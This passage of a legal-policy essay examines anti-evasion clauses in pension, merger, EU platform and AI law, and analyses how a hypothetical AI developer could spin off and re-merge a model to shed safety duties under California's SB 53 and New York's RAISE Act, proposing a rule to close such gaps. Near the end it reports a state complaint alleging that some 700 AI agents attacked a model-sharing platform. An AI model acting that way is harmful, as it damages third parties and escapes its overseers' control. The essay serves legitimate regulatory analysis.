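Renco argued that it was no longer in the controlled group, and that the deal had a legitimate purpose because RG Steel badly needed money. An arbitrator accepted that this purpose was real but still ruled against Renco, which had to pay $78 million. The Third Circuit upheld his decision in *Steelworkers Pension Trust v. The Renco Group Inc* (2021) because a transaction can have more than one principal purpose. The judges approved of how he separated Renco's decision to raise money from its decision about how to raise it. The need for cash explained the loan, but not why Renco pressed a reluctant lender to take shares. The arbitrator also relied on the size of the liability,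 Renco's efforts to hide the deal from the federal pension insurer, and testimony he found "less than credible".

The same mixture of motives can lead to opposite results in pension law and tax law. In tax law, a substantial business purpose can save a spin-off that also had a tax motive. Under the pension clause, section 1392(c), a company loses if evasion was a principal purpose, even if it also had good reasons. A legislature that expects companies to have plausible business reasons for everything they do would do better to copy the pension clause.

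### What a court can erase

The First Circuit's decision in *Sun Capital Partners III, LP v. New England Teamsters* (2013) exposed a serious limit of section 1392(c). Two private equity funds with the same sponsor wanted to buy a company that participated in an underfunded pension plan. They split the ownership 70 to 30, so neither reached 80 percent. An email listed the unfunded pension liability as a reason for the split, and a representative of the funds testified that avoiding it was a principal purpose.

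The pension plan still lost on this point. The judges read "without regard to" as an instruction to erase a transaction, which does not let a court write new terms or invent a transaction. The funds had agreed on the split in December 2006 and did not sign the purchase agreement until February 2007. Without the split, neither fund would have owned any of the company. The plan wanted the court to assume that one fund had bought 100 percent, as that fund had proposed in a letter of intent. But the letter was not binding, and the judges doubted the fund would have gone ahead on those terms. The Tax Court had refused to invent missing steps for a similar reason in *Esmark*.

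Section 1392(c) can therefore stop a company from escaping a liability it already has, but it does much less to stop a company from structuring itself in advance so that the liability never arises. Renco had owned all of RG Steel before the Cerberus deal, so disregarding the deal restored that ownership. An AI developer that moved its training work to a separate company before any safety duty applied would be closer to the Sun funds.

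A neighboring section on the termination of pension plans avoids part of this difficulty. The U.S. Code's *Treatment of transactions to evade liability; effect of corporate reorganization* applies if a principal purpose of a person entering into a transaction was to evade liability, and the transaction took effect within five years before the plan ended. That person is then liable "as if" it were a sponsor of the plan on the day the plan ended. Because Congress specified that status, a court does not have to work out who would have owned what. But unlike section 1392(c), this section has a fixed time limit, so an owner that expects trouble can act early and try to keep the plan going for more than five years afterward.

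### Merger notification and Canon's $6 billion share

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires the parties to many large acquisitions to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and then wait before they close the deal. Without the wait, the agencies might have to break up companies that have already combined. Under Regulation 801.90, the agencies must disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to notify and wait, and instead apply the Act to "the substance of the transaction".

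The agencies have used the rule only occasionally. In the 1980s, some investors tried to build up stakes in companies quietly by having an investment bank buy shares under agreements that let the investor take them over later. Each party stayed below the notification threshold, then $15 million. The Justice Department treated the banks as the investors' agents. Donald Trump agreed to pay $750,000 in one of these cases in 1988, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026).

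A later case is closer to a staged restructuring. In March 2016 Toshiba, which was in financial trouble, agreed to sell its medical equipment subsidiary to Canon. Toshiba needed to record the proceeds by the end of its financial year on March 31, which left too little time for an antitrust review, so the companies divided the sale into steps.

1. Toshiba reorganized the subsidiary's ownership into 20 voting shares, one non-voting share, and options to acquire almost 135 million ordinary shares.
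2. It sold the voting shares for $900 to a shell company set up for the purpose.
3. At the same time it sold Canon the non-voting share and the options for about $6 billion.
4. Canon later notified the American agencies. In December, after they had cleared the deal, it exercised the options, and the subsidiary bought back the shell's shares at a price fixed in advance.

Formally, neither purchase in March required notification. The agencies alleged that Canon had really bought the subsidiary that month, since it had paid the full price and carried all the risk, while the shell would receive the same fee however the business performed. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle the case. The combined $5 million was less than 0.1% of the purchase price, a small cost if the alternative was to miss the deadline.

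Canon eventually notified the agencies, so the parties had only delayed meeting the duty. FTC staff later explained that the rule covers delay as well as complete avoidance. If the review had found the deal unlawful, Toshiba would already have been paid and exited the deal. A clause that covered only permanent avoidance would also miss a safety duty that lapses between a spin-off and a re-merger.

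The staff also rejected the defense that Toshiba had a legitimate reason to hurry. In their view, the rule applies if the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba wanted money by March 31, and it could get the money by then only if nobody waited for a review. The rule does not apply to a structure that saves tax for reasons unrelated to the filing and also happens to avoid the filing. This test is better than looking for any business purpose, because nearly every company that evades a duty hopes to gain something commercially useful. But its authority is limited, because the cases that HSF Kramer describes all ended in settlements, and no judge in those cases had to decide whether the test was correct.

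An agency can also use the rule before a deal closes. In October 2025 the drug company Novo Nordisk offered to buy Metsera, an obesity drug developer, in two steps. White & Case's *Superior Until It Was Not* reports that Novo would have paid about $6.5 billion at signing, without antitrust clearance. On November 4 the FTC warned both companies, in a letter to their lawyers, that they could not escape review by "disaggregating an acquisition into multiple steps". Pfizer, which already had clearance, bought Metsera instead. A warning letter is especially useful where the harm from a delay cannot be repaired later, but the agency must learn of the plan in time to send one.

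### When the substance is outside the law

Regulation 801.90 cannot create a duty where the Act does not cover the substance of a deal. An investor who buys shares worth just less than the threshold to avoid a filing has not violated the rule, because the form and the substance of her purchase are the same.

A deal between Nvidia and Groq, a smaller company that designs chips for running AI models, is testing this limit. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay for a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology and hired its founder and other key employees. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion, while HSF Kramer gives $20 billion. Nvidia did not buy Groq, and the parties filed no notification. By September 2026 the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny.

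HSF Kramer argues that the rule does not apply to the Groq deal. The FTC's notification office has long held that a non-exclusive license is not an asset under the HSR rules, and hiring people does not require a filing. Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. The deal also lacked the features of earlier cases, such as a hidden agent or a price paid in full before a later step. The firm cites Judge Hand's remark that people may arrange their affairs to reduce their taxes, and says the same freedom should apply to notification.

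Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal had already argued in a March letter to Nvidia that a license to Groq's technology is worth much less to other companies now that the engineers who would have improved it work for Nvidia. This is a good argument that the deal may have harmed competition, but a weaker one that the deal was reportable, because it does not identify anything Nvidia acquired that the Act covers. HSF Kramer concedes that a license might be exclusive in substance if the seller dissolved after granting it, but Groq has not dissolved. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, also considers the case hard to prove because control of Groq did not change hands.

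The agencies can still challenge the deal under ordinary antitrust law, which does not depend on notification. But an anti-evasion clause cannot fix a definition that omits what the law needs to cover. If an AI law attached duties only to whoever owns a model, a developer might license its model to another company and let its staff move there, and that company would have no duties for the model.

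Agencies can narrow or widen a general rule through guidance. In 2003 FTC staff advised that special dividends (one-off payments to shareholders) could never be avoidance devices, but the FTC office has since withdrawn that advice. A company that pays a special dividend before a sale can therefore no longer rely on a blanket exemption.

### Splitting a platform under the Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose online services are an important route between businesses and their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets several thresholds. The company must have an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion. Its service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each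 of the last three years.

Article 13(1) of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a company to divide its services by "contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" in order to circumvent the Act's thresholds. For example, a company may not split a messaging service with 60 million users into two apps with 30 million each to stay below the user threshold. If it does, the European Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper. The Commission can also demand information from a company as soon as it suspects such a split.

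The company may answer that the two apps really are different products. Caratozzolo's *The Digital Markets Act in action* discusses the Commission's early practice on a similar claim, that what looks like one platform service is really several. Because the clause depends on purpose, it is weakest when a company has a plausible technical reason for the split. But under Article 3(8), the Commission can also investigate a company that falls below the numerical thresholds and designate it if it meets the broader criteria behind them. That procedure is slower, with a target of 12 months, but the Commission does not have to show why the company is below the thresholds.

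Moving one of the apps to a subsidiary would not avoid the Act's duties, because they apply to an "undertaking", which includes all businesses linked by direct or indirect control. The Act defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence", which could cover control by contract, like Matco's in the Deans Knight case. The Act's definitions therefore cover restructurings inside a group without a rule that treats separate steps as one transaction.

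Once the Commission has designated a gatekeeper, a stricter standard applies. Article 13(4) forbids any behavior that "undermines effective compliance" with the main duties, whatever its purpose. The designation lasts until the Commission changes or repeals it. A gatekeeper that restructures may ask for a review, but its duties remain in force in the meantime. It must also tell the Commission before carrying out any merger or acquisition involving digital services, even if merger law does not require a filing.

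Even so, Article 13 does not pass a designation on to a buyer outside the group. A buyer that is not yet a gatekeeper has two months to notify the Commission once it meets the thresholds. The Commission then has up to 45 working days to designate it, and the buyer has six more months to comply. Users could go without the main protections for about ten months, or longer if the buyer is too small to meet the financial threshold. Such a gap may be tolerable for rules about fair competition between online businesses.

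### The clause in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, contained an anti-evasion clause, section 22606(c)(2). The bill would have required developers of very expensive models to write and follow a safety protocol, to be able to shut a model down, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Both houses passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California and New York later enacted narrower AI laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

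The clause required courts that made two findings to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly and severally liable, so the state could collect the full amount from any of them.

1. In developing their corporate structure, the affiliates had taken steps to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
2. As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties, damages or injunctive relief.

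Suppose a technology company creates a subsidiary to train a model with $300 million of computing power. The subsidiary has $2 million in the bank, and the parent collects the revenue. The subsidiary then breaks the law in a way that injures people. The penalty for a first violation of that kind was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power, here up to $30 million, far more than the subsidiary has. Under section 22606(c)(2), a court could have made the parent pay.

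The clause made affiliates directly liable, so it would have worked even if the parent had set up the subsidiary years earlier. Unlike in Sun Capital, a court did not have to find a transaction to disregard. The clause also covered injunctions, so a court might have been able to bind the parent when an order against the subsidiary alone would have been useless.

The word "unreasonably" would have caused disputes because the bill gave no standard for telling reasonable corporate structures from unreasonable ones. Companies form subsidiaries largely to limit liability, which the law usually allows, and the legislature evidently did not want to penalize every developer that had one. A court might have asked whether the subsidiary had enough money or insurance for the risks it was taking. The bill also did not define "affiliated entities", so companies joined mainly by contract could have argued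 that the clause did not apply to them.

Its larger weakness was that it dealt only with remedies. It applied only when somebody had violated the law and the state or another claimant could not collect what the violator owed. If a restructuring ended the duty itself, there would be no violation and nothing to collect. If a model's new owner had enough money to pay, it would not apply either, whatever the reason for the transfer.

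The clause would not have covered a sale to an outsider, because the buyer is not an affiliate. The bill defined a developer as the person that performs a model's initial training or fine-tunes it on a very large scale, so a buyer that only ran the finished model was not a developer. The seller remained one, but several of its duties covered only copies it controlled. The shutdown requirement, for example, applied to models and copies "controlled by" the developer, and after the sale the buyer controlled them. Even without any intent to evade the law, the sale could have left nobody with a duty to be able to shut the model down.

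Other parts of the bill offered some protection against this. A developer could not make a model available for commercial use if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the developer would have had to assess it before selling it. A buyer that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning the model, and used enough computing power, would have become a developer itself. The definition of a "person" also included a group acting in concert, which would have made it harder to divide one training run among several companies. But a safety assessment at the time of sale would not replace monitoring and incident reports over the following years.

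### The four clauses compared

| | Section 1392(c) | Regulation 801.90 | Digital Markets Act, Article 13(1) | SB 1047, section 22606(c)(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any transaction | Any transaction or device | Dividing a platform service | Steps in building a corporate structure that frustrates recovery |
| State of mind | Evasion is a principal purpose | Purpose of avoiding the filing duty | Intent to circumvent the thresholds | Purposely and unreasonably avoiding liability |
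| What the court or agency disregards | The transaction | The transaction or device | The division, when deciding on designation | The separateness of affiliates |
| What follows | Liability as if the transaction had not happened | The Act applies to the substance | The Commission can still designate the company | Affiliates share liability |
| Sale to an outsider | Seller can remain liable | Parties must notify if the substance is reportable | Designation does not pass to the buyer | Not covered |

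All four clauses require some proof of purpose, and none has a presumption like the one section 355(e) of the tax code applies to spin-offs. Renco's lawyers and the Sun funds made purpose unusually easy to prove.

Section 1392(c) reaches furthest when a company sells to an outsider. Cerberus had no connection with Renco, but Renco owed the pension plan as if it had sold nothing. That remedy works for a debt because Renco could pay it without owning all of RG Steel. To keep a duty of conduct in force after a sale, a legislature would also have to bind the buyer, which may have had no part in the seller's plan to evade the duty.

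## How a staged restructuring could shed AI safety duties under current law

Two American states have passed laws imposing safety duties on the companies that train the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law has an anti-evasion clause like the one in SB 1047, so whether a restructuring sheds a duty depends on the ordinary wording that defines whom each law binds.

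### The person who trained the model

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, and the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act use nearly identical definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are persons that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it.

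Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, where "deploys" means making the model available to a third party. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Only large frontier developers face the civil penalties for breaking these rules, up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3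 million for repeat violations in New York. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law, but neither attorney general can seek those penalties from it.

None of this depends on who owns, sells or runs the model. That choice makes sense because the company that trains a model usually knows most about it, and California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". It also makes the status permanent, because selling a frontier model doesn't change who trained it. But many of the duties concern the developer's own models ("its frontier models"), and neither law specifies whether a model still counts as the developer's after a transfer.

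### Alder and Birch

Alder, a hypothetical developer, is a publicly traded Delaware company with no controlling shareholder. It earned $4 billion in 2026 and trained a new model that year with 3 × 10^26 operations, but has not yet released it.

1. On March 1, 2027, Alder transfers the model, and the 200 people who built it, to a new subsidiary called Birch.
2. On June 1 Alder spins Birch off by distributing Birch's shares to its own shareholders.
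3. On July 1 Birch releases the model to customers in California and New York. It has first fine-tuned the model, which means training it a little further, with another 10^25 operations. Birch earns $450 million by the end of the year.
4. On June 1, 2028, Birch merges back into Alder.

The table shows what happens to the duties if a court reads both laws literally.

| Step | Lapses | Survives or resumes | Arguable |
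|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to Birch | Nothing clearly | Alder's framework and reporting duties | Whether the transfer is itself a deployment |
| Spin-off | Alder's summaries of risks from internal use of this model | Alder's duties for its other models | Whether Alder must report incidents involving this model |
| Release by Birch | Transparency report, risk assessments and framework for this model | General law, such as consumer protection | Whether Birch is a frontier developer |
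| Re-merger | Nothing further | Framework, incident reports and internal-use summaries | Whether Alder owes a transparency report for a model already on sale |

The release weakens the safety duties most. Birch's employees built the model while working for Alder, but the law binds the company that trained the model, and Birch has only fine-tuned it. Read literally, the law lets Birch sell the model without publishing anything about its risks or reporting incidents.

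The employees lose some protection too. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. California's general whistleblower law would still cover them at Birch, but it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and Birch would not be breaking either AI law.

If Alder had sold the model directly to a stranger, the sale would probably have counted as a deployment, because it would have made the model available to a third party for use. Alder would then have owed a transparency report and summaries of its risk assessments. The staged route lets Alder argue that neither step is a deployment. On March 1, it transfers the model to its own subsidiary, which is arguably not a third party. On June 1, it distributes shares and transfers no model. Alder has given a new model to an outsider only if a court treats the two steps as one transaction,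 and neither law provides for that.

The restructuring could also weaken incident reporting. Suppose the model injures someone in September 2027. Alder is still a frontier developer, but it has to report only incidents that concern "its" models. California's 15-day reporting period also starts when the developer discovers the incident, and Alder has no right to see Birch's records. Some evidence suggests that New York's drafters expected a developer to keep reporting after others had changed its model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which Hochul said that a report on a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. But the amended act does not include that sentence, and a model modified by a customer is easier to call the developer's own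 than one the developer has given away.

The re-merger brings the model back under Alder's framework but does not make up for the year it spent outside it. A transparency report is due only for a new or substantially modified model, and Alder can argue that a model that has had customers for eleven months is neither. If Alder is right, nobody ever has to publish the risk assessments. Under Delaware's merger statute, the surviving company takes over the liabilities and duties of the company that merges into it, but if Birch never broke the law, it has no violation to pass on.

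Alder could also merge into Birch. Alder, which trained the model, would then no longer exist. A court would probably hold that Birch had taken Alder's place, since the merger statute transfers duties as well as debts, but it would have to decide whether one company can inherit another's status as the company that trained a model.

### What the affiliate rule adds

The affiliate rule defeats the simplest scheme, in which a rich company trains its model in a subsidiary with no revenue. The subsidiary is a frontier developer because it trained the model, and its parent's revenue makes it a large one. But the rule only affects whether a frontier developer counts as large. A company that trained nothing is not a frontier developer, so Birch isn't one even before the spin-off. The Digital Markets Act avoids this problem by placing its duties on the whole corporate group.

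A parent company could exploit the same weakness through a short-lived subsidiary. The subsidiary would train a model, transfer it to a sister company and dissolve, much as the Averill Corporation did in 1928, so the company that trained the model would no longer exist. The state's best reply is that the parent "initiated the training" by ordering and paying for it. That is plausible, but the definition also depends on how much computing power the person itself used or intended to use.

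Even if Birch counted as a frontier developer, it might not be a large one. In 2027 the test uses revenue from 2026, when Birch did not exist, and after the spin-off Alder is no longer its affiliate. In 2028 the test uses revenue from 2027, when Alder was Birch's parent from March to May. If Alder earned a steady $400 million a month that year, whether Birch is large depends on how much of that revenue a court adds to Birch's own $450 million.

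| What the court adds to Birch's revenue | Total | Is Birch large in 2028? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because Alder is no longer an affiliate | $450 million | No |
| Alder's revenue for the three months when it was an affiliate | $1.65 billion | Yes |
| Alder's revenue for all of 2027 | $5.25 billion | Yes |

The first reading fits the words best, since "its affiliates" most naturally means its current affiliates. The second requires splitting a figure that both laws call "annual". On the first reading, Birch would face none of the civil penalties described above until 2029, unless it acquired an affiliate with more revenue.

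New York's RAISE Act originally avoided this problem. Its test was whether a developer had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, and a total of past spending does not reset each year. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the March 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test.

The affiliate rule is stronger when one person controls both companies after a spin-off. A founder with most of the votes in Alder would also receive most of the votes in Birch, so the companies would remain affiliates. Neither law defines control, so a court might also find it in a contract, as the Supreme Court of Canada found the equivalent of control in Matco's agreement with Deans Knight. If Birch could run the model only on Alder's computers and needed Alder's consent for major decisions, the state would have a good case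 that Alder controlled Birch.

### Persons acting in concert

New York defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", while SB 53 does not define the word. If Alder and Birch were such a group, New York would treat them as one person that had both trained and released the model, so it would not matter that Birch had trained almost nothing. The state would not have to prove that anyone meant to evade the law.

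This is New York's best argument against the restructuring. Alder could reply that the phrase ends a list of organizations, such as partnerships, joint ventures and syndicates, and that it covers people who train a model together. Birch did not exist during the training.

The argument also depends on evidence of cooperation after June 1, 2027, when the two companies have separate boards and may compete. A written agreement to merge again, dated May 2027, would be strong evidence. Without one, a court would have to infer a shared plan from the timing and documents, as the Court of Claims did with Minute Maid's purchase of Tenco.

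### Whose computing power counts

Both laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning toward a model's total compute. Birch's fine-tuned version therefore totals 3.1 × 10^26 operations and is still a frontier model, even though Birch added only about 3 percent of those operations.

It is less clear that this makes Birch a frontier developer. The definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the model threshold, and Birch itself used a tenth of that. The state could answer that the threshold expressly includes the original run, so anyone who trains the model further meets it. SB 53 also instructs courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes, which New York's act does not.

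The narrower reading is still more convincing, because under the broader one a small company that spent a few thousand dollars adjusting a freely available frontier model would become a frontier developer. California's legislature wanted to avoid imposing that burden. But even the narrower reading limits what Birch can do during its year of independence. If Birch starts training a successor model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, it becomes a frontier developer immediately. It must then publish a transparency report for any new frontier model it deploys, whoever trained it.

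### Notice to the regulator

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law comes closest to addressing transfers directly. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years and "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

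Alder would therefore have to renew its statement when it transferred the model to Birch. The renewal gives the state a chance to ask questions before the spin-off, but the statute does not require Alder to name the recipient. The statement must list the developer's addresses, contacts and owners, though a publicly traded company need only list owners with at least 50 percent. The office that runs the register can require further information, so it could ask who now holds the model. It can also issue rules to implement the statute, but a rule that made Birch a developer would be hard to reconcile with the statute's definition.

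Birch itself probably does not have to file, because the act requires disclosure only from large frontier developers. The penalty provision refers to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without the disclosure the section requires, but the act never defines such a model. If a court applied the provision to Birch anyway, the fine would be $1,000 a day, or $336,000 for the 336 days between the release and the re-merger. That is less than 0.1 percent of what Birch earned in its first six months.

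### The transfer clause New York dropped

An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have bound Birch. The text that Hochul signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), covered anyone who received full intellectual property rights to a frontier model, including the right to resell it, from a seller that kept none of those rights. The recipient "shall be considered the large developer" and had to meet all the act's requirements from then on, regardless of why the parties made the transfer, how much the recipient earned, or whether it had trained anything.

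The clause worked much like a successor-obligor clause in a bond indenture and had a similar weakness. A seller could prevent the clause from applying by keeping one small right, such as a license to use the model for research. The seller would then still be the large developer, but the company that ran the model would have no duties.

An even earlier draft, S6953-A, combined the transfer clause with a near copy of SB 1047's provision on disregarding corporate formalities. The bill no longer contained that provision when the legislature passed it in June 2025. The transfer clause stayed in the bill and may have been law for about a week, since the original act took effect on March 19, 2026, according to Baker McKenzie, and Hochul signed its replacement on March 27.

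The public explanations for the replacement do not mention transfers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her opening proposal to legislators as almost word for word SB 53, which never had a transfer clause. Most likely, the clause disappeared along with the definition that contained it, and nobody decided that recipients should be free of duties.

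### A change of provider under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The definition has no revenue test, so a company can be a provider from its first day. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties, if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. Transferring the model to another company does not change that total.

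Article 25 expressly covers a change of provider, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that schools use to assess students. Another company takes over the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider then no longer has a provider's obligations for that system, but ordinarily has to give the new provider information and technical help.

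Alder's model is a general-purpose model, so Article 25 does not settle who its provider is. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies such a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Birch's fine-tuning uses far less. EU law is still less favorable to the restructuring than California or New York law. Birch would be the first company to sell the model in Europe, and would do so under its own name and with the team that developed it. European courts give great weight to a law's purpose, so they would probably find that Birch had developed the model or had it developed. That would be less certain if Alder had already released the model in Europe.

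### Lawful ways around the Act

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) is the most systematic study of how companies might get around the Act. It uses "avoision" for conduct on the line between avoidance and evasion. To count as avoision, conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run contrary to its intent, and make economic sense for the company. The paper sorts ways of getting around the Act by what each one targets.

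- Some companies could try to stay outside the Act's scope. For example, a firm might run its model abroad and have a person there use the output to make a decision about someone in the EU, then argue that only the decision had reached Europe.
- A company could claim an exemption, by presenting commercial work as scientific research or by releasing a model as open source on terms that make it nearly useless to others.
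- A company could aim for a category with lighter duties. It might train a small model to imitate a large one and so stay below 10^25 operations. A provider might also define its system's intended purpose so narrowly that customers who go beyond it become providers themselves.

In the last example, the provider's role shifts to someone else, which is also what Alder is trying to do by restructuring. But the taxonomy includes no spin-off or merger. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that most of their examples are predictions, because companies had had little time to react to the Act. They support these predictions with analogies from other fields, such as Japan's practice of killing about 330 whales a year under a research exemption.

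Alder's plan meets the first two conditions under American law but probably fails the third. California can collect at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53, a trivial sum for a company that earns $4 billion. Alder can also weaken its framework without restructuring, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A spin-off would be far more expensive and disruptive than compliance. For now, a safety duty is more likely to lapse by accident, when a developer separates a unit for commercial reasons and nobody notices that the duty no longer applies. That would change if legislatures added expensive duties, such as a requirement to delay a release. The incentive to restructure is already larger in Europe, because fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue.

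### OpenAI, xAI and SpaceX

AI developers have already restructured on a large scale. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization that made its business a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' profits. The nonprofit that had controlled the business became the OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26 percent of the new company's shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI said it restructured partly to make it easier to raise capital.

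Some of OpenAI's safety commitments survived its restructuring because the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could object in advance, and OpenAI needed to satisfy both. It accepted conditions in a memorandum of understanding with California, and Delaware set out similar ones in a statement of no objection. On questions of safety and security, the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation kept its authority to stop the release of a model. Commitments can therefore pass through a restructuring intact if somebody writes them into the terms. But the attorneys general had this influence because a charity was involved, and Alder, an ordinary company, would not need their approval.

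Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, merged with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined company in February 2026. Musk gave commercial reasons for both deals, including the use of X's data and a plan to build data centers in space. The first merger came about six months before SB 53 became law. Neither deal helped xAI avoid being a large frontier developer, since X and SpaceX each earn well over $500 million a year. Their revenue probably would have counted even without the mergers, because Musk controlled all three companies.

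In August 2025 xAI published a risk management framework as a voluntary policy, which on its own would not bind a successor. California's SB 53 has since required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. As long as xAI remains a separate subsidiary, it still owes that duty because it is the company that trained its models. If SpaceX absorbed xAI completely, California would have to rely on merger law to show that SpaceX had inherited xAI's status as a large frontier developer.

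California has also sued without first deciding which company trained a model. On November 16, 2026, it sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over a July cyberattack in which, according to the complaint, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state seeks court orders and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

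A suit like this could name Birch as easily as Alder, because these laws apply to businesses in general. But the state would first have to show that Birch had misled or endangered people, whereas a transparency report is due by the time a model is released, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

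## A collapsing rule for AI safety duties

No published proposal appears to apply the step-transaction doctrine to AI safety duties. In the closest work, a study of avoision, Yew and colleagues recommend that EU lawmakers clarify the AI Act's scope, tighten its exemptions through technical standards, and consider requiring independent risk assessments. Those changes would close particular loopholes but would not let a court treat the steps of a restructuring as a single transaction. The rule proposed below is original, with parts borrowed from the tax cases and the anti-evasion statutes.

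### What would trigger the rule

A collapsing rule would work better if it applied whenever a safety duty ends or shrinks while the model stays in use, since that is the result the legislature wants to prevent. A trigger based on a change of ownership, as in section 355(e) of the tax code, or on a transfer of substantially all assets, as in a successor-obligor clause, would not reliably catch Alder, the hypothetical developer that spins off a new model in a company called Birch and takes it back a year later.

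The trigger also has to cover duties not yet due. Alder had not released its model when it transferred the model to Birch, so it did not yet owe a transparency report. A rule limited to existing duties would miss that report. In Sun Capital, the judges refused to invent a deal that the parties had never made. A court would have an easier task here, because it would only have to determine which duties the statute attaches to a release.

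The statute must then define "the model". *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), points out that developers often build models by fine-tuning or combining existing ones, which makes it hard to say when a model is new. A developer can also distill a model, which means training a smaller one to imitate it. An earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act referred to smaller models with "similar or equivalent capabilities", but applying that phrase requires measuring capabilities. It would be simpler to cover every version that anyone fine-tunes or distills from the original, though this would include some weak and harmless ones.

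A developer might also transfer everything except the model. In the Groq deal, as HSF Kramer describes it, Nvidia took a nonexclusive license and hired key employees instead of buying shares or assets. An AI developer could similarly send its research team and a data center to a new company with no revenue, which would train its own model and owe only the lighter duties of a small developer. A rule triggered by the movement of staff and computing power would cover this, but it might also cover engineers who resign to start a business. The rule should therefore apply only if the developer itself transferred both the team and the computing resources.

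### Which steps belong together

A developer could escape the binding commitment test by not committing to later steps in advance, and the interdependence test by giving each step an independent purpose. For example, Alder might say that it put the model in a subsidiary to protect itself from lawsuits, a purpose the subsidiary serves even without a spin-off. The end result test would apply to a planned round trip if the state could find evidence of the plan.

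A presumption like the one in section 355(e) would make that evidence less important. For example, steps within 24 months of each other would count as one plan unless the developer proved otherwise. A developer could wait until the period ended, but frontier models become outdated so quickly that waiting would often cost more than complying. However, a developer with no plan would have to prove that it had none.

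A test for safety duties won't work well if its result depends on the last step of a restructuring. In Gordon, the Supreme Court would not let a couple's tax for 1961 depend on what a company did in 1963. Birch would face the same problem if its duty to publish a report in July 2027 depended on whether it merged back into Alder in June 2028. The rule should apply as soon as the duty would otherwise end, and a later re-merger should count only as evidence of what the developer had planned.

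### Purpose and proof

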